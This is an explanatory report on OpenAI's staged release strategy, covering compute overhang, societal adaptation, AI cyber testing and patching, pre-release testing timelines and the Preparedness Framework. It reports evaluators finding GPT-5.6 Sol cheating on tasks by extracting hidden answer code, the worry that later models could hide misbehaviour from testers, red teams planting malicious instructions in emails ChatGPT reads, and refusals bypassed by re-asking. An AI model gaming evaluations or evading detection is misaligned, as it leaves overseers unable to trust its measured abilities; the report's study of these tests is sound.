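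The reply also defines spare computing power too narrowly. A company can move busy chips to a new method if that method is good enough, much as laboratories quickly put large resources into reasoning. A larger fleet therefore makes a bigger jump possible, even if all its chips are already in use serving customers.

Another defence is that OpenAI needs chips to release its models. Altman's 2025 remark about capacity supports this, because more hardware would have let OpenAI release models it was keeping private. Buying chips can therefore reduce unreleased capability while increasing the computing power available for a future breakthrough, so using the word "overhang" for both hides a trade-off.

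Altman could also argue that other companies would buy the chips anyway, so OpenAI's restraint would slow only OpenAI. That may be true, but he would have to give up the original argument that an early start is safer because it comes before hardware is abundant. If hardware will become abundant whatever OpenAI does, starting early can use up only the chips that exist at the time.

Lovely's objection to the 2023 argument is strong, and OpenAI's later writing makes it stronger. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that more computing power drives progress, and that important new algorithms tend to come from people who have access to it. OpenAI had concluded around 2017 that it needed far more computing power than it had planned. If Pachocki is right, buying chips adds hardware and also makes it more likely that someone will find a method to exploit it. He thought the strongest argument for training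 much smarter models soon was the need to build defences against other AI systems, and he did not mention a compute overhang.

He nevertheless hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Landymore reported. Unlike delaying a model's release, delaying its training does not build up unreleased capability. But if chips keep arriving during a pause, developers can train a larger model when it ends. A long pause would therefore also need limits on computing power, such as the limit OpenAI suggested in 2023, or a gradual return to full speed.

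## Did society use the time to adapt?

Society used some of the time to adapt. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, Britain has a public institute that can measure what the strongest models do, and large companies have used new models to repair thousands of flaws in their software. But the European Union has postponed the main duties in its AI law, federal testing in the United States is voluntary, and many American schools still had no AI policy in 2025. On one measure, defenders now have less time to prepare for each new capability.

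### What counts as adaptation

Evidence that society adapted would include public bodies that understand the technology, working defences against misuse, rules in force, and new habits in schools, elections and workplaces. A law that has passed but doesn't yet apply shows only that adaptation has begun.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has access to it. Filtering a model's answers or restricting who can use it therefore doesn't count, because both change what people can get from the model.

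Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its computers. The company can hide employees' contact details to make the attack harder to attempt, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to spot such emails so that fewer attacks succeed (defence). It can also mix false documents in with real ones so that a successful thief gains less (remedy).

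To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check whether it works, and then repeat the process. Bernardi and colleagues call the ability to keep doing this resilience, the word OpenAI adopted in 2026. They recommended staged release because it gives people more time to adapt, but warned that time alone may not be enough. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

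They also doubted that developers could control dangerous capabilities for long, because the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues similarly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting access to a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, only delays the point at which almost anyone has it. Toner calls the period between the ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

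Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of model weights, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities. Toner warned that the buffer might still be too short, and that the idea applies to misuse by people, not to AI systems that escape human control.

Toner's buffer ends when anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's argument relies on a different period, the time between one of its models and the next, when the public can get used to the weaker one. OpenAI can space out its own releases, but it has little control over when the buffer ends.

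### Law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its most extensive duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or grade students. According to The National Law Review, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties in July 2026, less than a week before the first of them would have applied.

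| Rule | Adopted | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses of AI | 2024 | February 2025 |
| EU duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 |

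The first high-risk duties will therefore apply at least six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them, which is longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Bernardi and colleagues had warned about this kind of shortage of institutional capacity.

American states moved faster, but with narrower laws. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and New York's law is similar. These laws help governments identify risks, but they don't require hospitals or water companies to prepare for them.

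President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an order Trump signed in June 2026 asks but does not require developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Open models are the ones that end Toner's buffer, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cybersecurity risk and reportedly leaves out open ones.

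### Public testing

Governments have made clearer progress in testing. In May 2024, Bernardi and colleagues wrote that Britain's AI Safety Institute had not yet received leading models before their release. One explanation was that companies struggled to coordinate with institutes in several countries. As a result, developers had released leading models that no public body had tested.

The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), has become one of the main sources of evidence about how well models can hack. It tests them on short tasks and on two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it was the first model to complete both ranges.

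AISI has also measured how long defenders have before such abilities spread to open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested open models on 70 short tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the network attack, it matched a model almost seven months older. In tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

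The network had no active defenders, so the test can't show how the models would fare against a well-protected company. AISI also cautioned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, used the group's own index to put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. That makes it less certain that the buffer is still shrinking, but both estimates leave defenders well under a year.

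Safeguards did little to slow the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with the older closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

### Repairing software before attackers catch up

Cybersecurity offers the best test of whether people can use a buffer, because defenders knew what was coming and had tools to prepare for it. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found when it used an older model on an earlier version.

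OpenAI argued that limiting such models to a very small group would leave too many defenders without them. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published that April, describes a plan to give vetted defenders access in tiers. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't operate such models themselves, so OpenAI planned to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. It wrote that there was "a limited window of time to get it right". OpenAI later offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*. But it initially restricted its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

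In open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, repairs have been much slower than discoveries of flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, well within a buffer of several months, but there were too few people to check and fix so many. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

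Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because the usual 90-day period for repairs had only begun. But by 2 November its public record listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The count of 217 fixes is probably too low. In September, Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws in one place and listed 202 in another. Even twice as many fixes would cover only about 1% of the findings. However, the findings include duplicates, minor flaws and false alarms. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six low-severity. There are therefore far fewer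 dangerous flaws awaiting repair than the total suggests, though nobody knows how many.

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been overstated. But the project aimed to repair flaws before attackers could use them, so the low number could also mean that the defence worked.

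Companies that control their own code have done better. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. To reduce the burden on volunteers, GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

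Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because the changed code shows them where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is still exposed. In tests that Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June, Mythos took 31 minutes to turn a Windows patch into its first demonstration attack. It also built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches.

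In October, Epoch AI got similar results from GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. The model used Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The two tests weren't identical, so GLM-5.3 may still be well behind Mythos in other respects. But for this skill, the buffer lasted less than seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

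*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos found. Outages that month at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator suggested that hurried patching was causing failures. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked.

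### Schools, elections and work

Schools adapted to AI much more slowly than their students did. The research organisation RAND surveyed American schools in spring 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, for *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025). It found that 54% of students were using AI for school, but only 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on it. Over 80% of students said teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

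Election law has mostly responded to forged images and recordings, which more than two dozen US states now restrict in campaigns. These restrictions don't cover persuasion in private conversations with a chatbot, which may matter more. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people in Canada and Poland talked to chatbots that argued for a candidate. Among voters who had opposed that candidate, support shifted by about ten percentage points. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign would first have to persuade voters to start the conversation.

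The evidence on how AI has affected work is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An average across all workers can hide a change that mainly affects people looking for their first job.

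Both studies predate the most capable agents of 2026. The small overall effects they found may also mean that workplaces have had little to adapt to so far. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability can affect the economy. That delay gives workers and governments time, but it also means they have learned little about large-scale job losses from today's models.

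### What OpenAI's leaders think

In February 2026, Altman told an audience in New Delhi that the world was not prepared for the speed of AI progress, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). He called the pace "stressful and anxiety-inducing" and proposed an international body like the one that monitors nuclear energy. In September, Pachocki wrote that he feared "no one is prepared" for what will follow if AI keeps improving this fast. He saw only a "narrow window" for using the best models to secure critical systems.

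A few days before Pachocki's essay, Altman gave a more cheerful account of the past. "It has all gone quite well so far," he said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, and "we have risen to this challenge all along the way". He also expected the next models to be "sobering for everybody".

These statements can all be true, because society may have coped with weak systems without preparing for strong ones. But OpenAI's case for releasing AI in steps is that coping with weak systems is how society prepares for strong ones. If the company's chief scientist is right, seven years of releases had not prepared society enough. Altman's verdict also leaves out people who have not fared well, including the families now suing OpenAI.

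Both men have reasons to reassure and to warn. Altman's reassurance defends OpenAI's record, while warnings make its models sound powerful and support its offer to supply the defences. Pachocki's judgement deserves somewhat more weight because it counts against a central promise of his own company's policy, and because he had seen unreleased results. However, he knows much more about the models than about how ready schools, courts or hospitals are.

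Some of the preparation has barely begun. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a team to study how free societies should be restructured for advanced AI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the team's head, Ball (2026), argued in a personal capacity that governments have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can replace them all, people could keep the right to vote and still lose most of their power. None of the new laws, tests or software repairs described above deals with that problem, and Ball wrote that the team had "many more questions than we have answers".

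### Would the institutions exist without ChatGPT?

Nobody can measure how much OpenAI's releases helped society adapt, because we can't observe a world in which it kept its models private. Defenders can argue that governments would have done even less without the releases, while critics can reply that governments would have had more time and less to deal with. The order of events can't settle this, but it can be used to test the claim that public experience with ChatGPT created the institutions.

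The claim looks strong in Britain. The government announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, and held the first international AI safety summit that November. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. Governments had known about language models for years without doing anything comparable.

The EU was going to regulate AI even without ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed its law 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and by then member states had largely negotiated their own version, which already covered general-purpose AI. ChatGPT did make the subject urgent, and the final law includes stricter duties for the most powerful models.

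Mythos Preview is the hardest case for the claim, because the public couldn't use it, yet a credible demonstration to experts was enough to make governments act. Anthropic announced the model, gave it to selected organisations and let outsiders test it. Within two months, companies were fixing software on an unusual scale and the US president had signed an order on AI and cyber defence. Chatham House links the limited release of such models to both the order and the decision by the United States and China to reopen talks on AI safety.

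ChatGPT may still have contributed. AISI, which confirmed what Mythos could do, grew out of the response to ChatGPT, and officials who had used chatbots were probably readier to believe the warnings. This supports the view that the public needed to experience AI at some point, but it doesn't show that the public has to use each new model before governments will prepare for it.

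## How long did OpenAI test its models before release?

OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of its training and its release. For later models, most outside testers whose access is on record had one to four weeks, and OpenAI ran its own tests for catastrophic risks in GPT-4o in one week. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that testing shrank from six months to a week.

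### What a testing period measures

The longest figures for testing time count from the end of training, which was about seven months before release for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that OpenAI was also changing the model during those months. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, partly with data from ChatGPT, which the public had started using in the meantime. Iterative deployment worked as intended here, because releasing a weaker model helped OpenAI reduce this problem in GPT-4.

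Some people outside the company used GPT-4 before this work was finished. In 2022 Microsoft tried it in a new version of Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, according to a letter to Altman from US Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan.

Outside testers get much less time. METR tested o3 for 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. Such tests usually overlap with OpenAI's own, so adding the two periods would count the same days twice.

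OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts, or about 12 hours each. This total measures effort, not how long the testing lasted. Twenty-five people working full-time for five weeks would also put in 5,000 hours, and they would get to know the model much better but bring fewer kinds of expertise.

OpenAI often spends the least time testing the final version of a model. Even GPT-4, which critics now cite as the example of patient testing, had only days of testing in its final form. OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, after months of testing similar versions.

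### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Many of the figures in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. It covers only testers whose access time was disclosed, so its figures may not be typical. The one-week figure for GPT-4o comes from a July 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, and the GPT-4.1 entry comes from a TechCrunch report that AllSides (2025) excerpted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the tests of GPT-6 Astra but not how long they took.

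| Model and release | Reported testing period | Outside testers and their access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 7 months from the end of training to release | More than 50 experts, with early versions and unfinished safeguards | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1 week for OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests; about 10 weeks of outside red teaming before launch | Red teamers, with a series of unfinished versions | Sun Journal; miclchen |
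| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days | METR | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR, with an earlier version | miclchen |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Not disclosed at launch | Not disclosed at launch; no system card | AllSides |
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | METR, with earlier versions | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks for METR; 2 weeks for tests of hidden malicious instructions | Over 400 people in all, some with the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI; miclchen |
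| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks | METR | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | SecureBio, a biosecurity group, with two unreleased versions | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | METR, with the final version, one without safeguards, and raw reasoning | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not stated | Outside testers tried to get round its safeguards | OpenAI |

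In July 2025 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggested at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks. Outside red teamers had worked with GPT-4o for much longer than that before its launch. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release, but actively worked on it for only three weeks. For the other models in the table, the disclosed periods for METR and SecureBio were all shorter than 20 business days.

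In April 2023, OpenAI wrote that making AI systems safer might sometimes take longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. By 2026, its release schedule made that difficult. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and at that pace OpenAI would have to test about four models at once to give each one seven months of testing.

OpenAI could reply that a small step between models needs less testing than a large one. That is reasonable if most of the earlier test results still apply, but less reassuring when a small step crosses a danger threshold, as GPT-5.4 did in cybersecurity.

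### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the launch told the *Washington Post* that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May 2024 launch date. Before those tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the model. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

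A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He considered this enough time but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". The team had prepared in advance, with practice runs and human evaluators on call in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

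The fallback is a good argument against the charge that the tests could not have changed anything. But it covered only dangers that the team could recognise within the week, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, also had limited time. The preparedness team concluded, "Let's not do it again." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some audio and visual features for further work.

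Outside red teamers also tested versions of GPT-4o before and after that week, from early March until late June, six weeks after the launch. OpenAI could therefore use some of their findings only in later updates.

### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, almost three months after people began using the model. Until then, outsiders could not read the company's full account of what it had tested.

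OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", meaning it was not among the most advanced. Yet OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

OpenAI may still have run the tests when it releases a model without a card, but customers and researchers don't have the evidence. In this case, OpenAI also decided which models were important enough to need a card. That decision matters more under iterative deployment, because many small releases can add up to a large change even if none of them seems to deserve a full report.

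### The *Financial Times* report on o3

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had been given just days to evaluate the company's latest models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The same person called the faster schedule "reckless", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

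METR said its work on o3 took "only three weeks", which is still longer than a few days. The two accounts can both be true because OpenAI gave different groups access at different times. On 20 December 2024, the company had invited outside researchers to apply to test o3, as Willison noted while following the announcement live. Outside testing could have lasted almost four months from that invitation, but OpenAI kept changing the model during that time.

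An anonymous person familiar with GPT-4's testing told the *Financial Times* that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months in. This is one person's recollection, without details of what the capabilities were. If it is right, testers with a week or two would have missed them.

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had not fully kept a promise to fine-tune its models for dangerous tasks, such as biological ones, to see what a determined attacker could do with them. This fine-tuning requires specially made data and outside experts. OpenAI had done it only to a limited extent, with older and less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. For example, the safety report for o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models.

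Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made its work faster, and that there was no agreed standard for tests like fine-tuning. A few months later it used fine-tuning to test gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, and OpenAI says it changed the process in response.

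### "Code red" and GPT-5.2

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released its well-received Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. The Information and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the memo, and OpenAI executives later discussed it openly. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

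It is less certain whether competition changed the launch date. The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had moved the launch forward from later in December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. Simo, the executive in charge of OpenAI's products, told journalists that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason for its release date.

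These reports are about priorities and the launch date, and they don't establish that OpenAI shortened its safety tests. Simo's answer doesn't settle the question either, since a company can work on a model for months and finish the release version only days before launch. METR's dated list of its evaluations, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, has no entry for GPT-5.2. The list includes no OpenAI models between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although other groups tested some of the models in between.

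### What automation can speed up

OpenAI ran automated tests on o3 throughout its training and on several intermediate versions, then ran a final round on the versions it was considering for release. One test had more than 100 hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had the model try each puzzle 16 times, which makes at least 1,600 attempts. Computers can run these attempts at the same time and check the answers automatically, so a company with enough hardware can repeat the test quickly.

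Much of the slow human work goes into creating such a test. To measure how well experts correct faulty laboratory instructions, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions. It could then compare o3, GPT-5 and other models with those scores without asking the scientists again. This supports OpenAI's claim that testing can become faster without becoming less thorough.

But tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that one of its biological threat tests was close to its limit, and in GPT-5's that its standard test of forbidden requests no longer gave a useful signal. People then have to create harder tests, and a company that releases models faster has less time to do this between releases.

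Automated graders also need human checks. OpenAI used a model to look for factual errors in GPT-5's answers. In 75% of cases, human reviewers agreed with the model about whether a claim was true. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did.

Other tests rely on people to find weaknesses. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing to see whether the model could help someone plan a violent attack. They compared its answers with o3's without knowing which model had written which, and judged GPT-5's safer 65% of the time. Two other groups spent two weeks trying to plant malicious instructions in material that ChatGPT reads, such as emails. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI improved its protections before the launch but left some of the work for later.

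Testers also need time to learn how to draw out the full abilities of a new kind of model. METR tested o1-preview for six days and found no sign that the model was more capable than the best public models, but could not confidently say how capable it might be. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester's software suits an older type of model. OpenAI warns in its system cards that more prompting or fine-tuning could reveal abilities its tests missed. A short test can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but a short test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

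### Which version the testers examined

A former OpenAI technical employee told the *Financial Times* that it was bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, instead of the model the public would get. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Outside testers often worked with unfinished versions. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3, and SecureBio had two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final release candidates of o3. It also gave several versions to red teamers testing how the model handled images, then combined their results, so readers can't tell which version had a given weakness.

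A late checkpoint is probably a fair guide to what a model knows or how well it writes code, because the last stages of training seldom change these abilities much. They can greatly change the model's willingness to use them, so a late checkpoint is a less reliable guide to that. The early version of GPT-4 gave detailed help with harmful requests that the launch version usually refused, although both came from the same underlying model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also changed the model's manner far more than its abilities.

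OpenAI's final round of automated tests should catch a large late change to a model if one of the tests measures it. To check the claim that two versions are nearly identical, outsiders would need results from the same tests on both.

Early access also gives the company time to retrain the model if testers find a serious problem weeks before launch. By the time the final version is ready, it may be too late to change it. The best arrangement is to test early versions at length and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

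### The same three weeks, with different access

METR spent about three weeks on o3 and three weeks on GPT-5, but it learned much more the second time. OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5's reasoning, which METR searched with another AI model. The search exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it trained and tested the model, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that increased access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

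Even good access may not produce a clear result. In June 2026, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

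The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. More weeks of testing on the same tasks would not have made the estimate robust, because METR needed tasks that the model could not cheat on.

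METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress. It also warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide, however long it lasts.

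A very short testing period is still informative, because it limits what testers can have done. In one week, a prepared team can run existing tests and spot an obvious danger, but it will miss a problem that takes two months to find. It also won't have time to retrain the model, test it again and let reviewers question the results.

Finding a problem before release is also of limited use if the company launches anyway. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent several weeks testing GPT-5's reasoning version before its release. Its testers reported that the model could do better at recognising and helping people in mental distress, a weakness OpenAI had also seen in earlier models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and did not announce until October that it had retrained the model for such conversations. A year later, OpenAI acted on its own findings about GPT-6.1 Astra and dropped the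 model before the public could use it.

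## How were reasoning models and computer-using agents released?

OpenAI released most of its reasoning models and computer-using agents to paying customers first and to wider groups within days or weeks. A computer-using agent acts through a browser, a desktop or code instead of only writing replies. From February 2026, OpenAI also based access on how much it trusted users, and reserved the strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders. It often used lessons from one model to change the safeguards of a later one, but the stages within a single release were usually too short to change much.

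### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three capabilities meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: the capability could plausibly cause such harm, tests can measure it, older tools could not already do the same, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo.

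| Tracked capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
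| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. If the rating is for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own unauthorised actions before its staff use it on a large scale. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only security controls, such as protection against theft of its weights.

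At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified them in 2025, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model might be Critical. On 18 August, it was still promising the update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

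OpenAI rates a model by running automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a warning sign. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, leaders from across the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can first ask for more work, such as trials with experts. It then uses a second report to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The group can only make recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision with oversight from a committee of the board.

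OpenAI can rate a model High even if it doesn't exceed every warning score. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model could help a novice with biology. On 322 virology questions, Astra scored 56%, above the warning score of 31%, which is about what an expert at the 80th percentile gets. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the warning score of 54%. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

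Critics objected to two parts of the 2025 Preparedness Framework. The first was OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, which it now handles through its usage rules and its investigations of influence operations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing, arguing that a model able to talk almost anyone into almost anything would be dangerous however well society prepared. The second was the standard for High safeguards, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls "super vague". OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no number for what is sufficient, so careful readers could disagree about whether the same test results meet the standard.

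### The clause about rivals

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for that capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

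The best argument for the clause is that OpenAI's strictest filters would stop few terrorists if a rival published the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Anyone OpenAI turned away could use the rival's model instead, while the filters would still obstruct honest biologists.

But this lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard, which OpenAI only has to exceed. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. And if its model is more capable or easier to use than the rival's, weakening its safeguards would still help some attackers.

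The duty to announce a change is probably the most useful check, since outsiders could then object. However, the Safety Advisory Group already considers other companies' releases whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's carelessness could influence an ordinary decision without any announcement. OpenAI's published case for releasing GPT-6 Astra relies on its own safeguards, not on this clause.

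### From o1-preview to the ChatGPT browser

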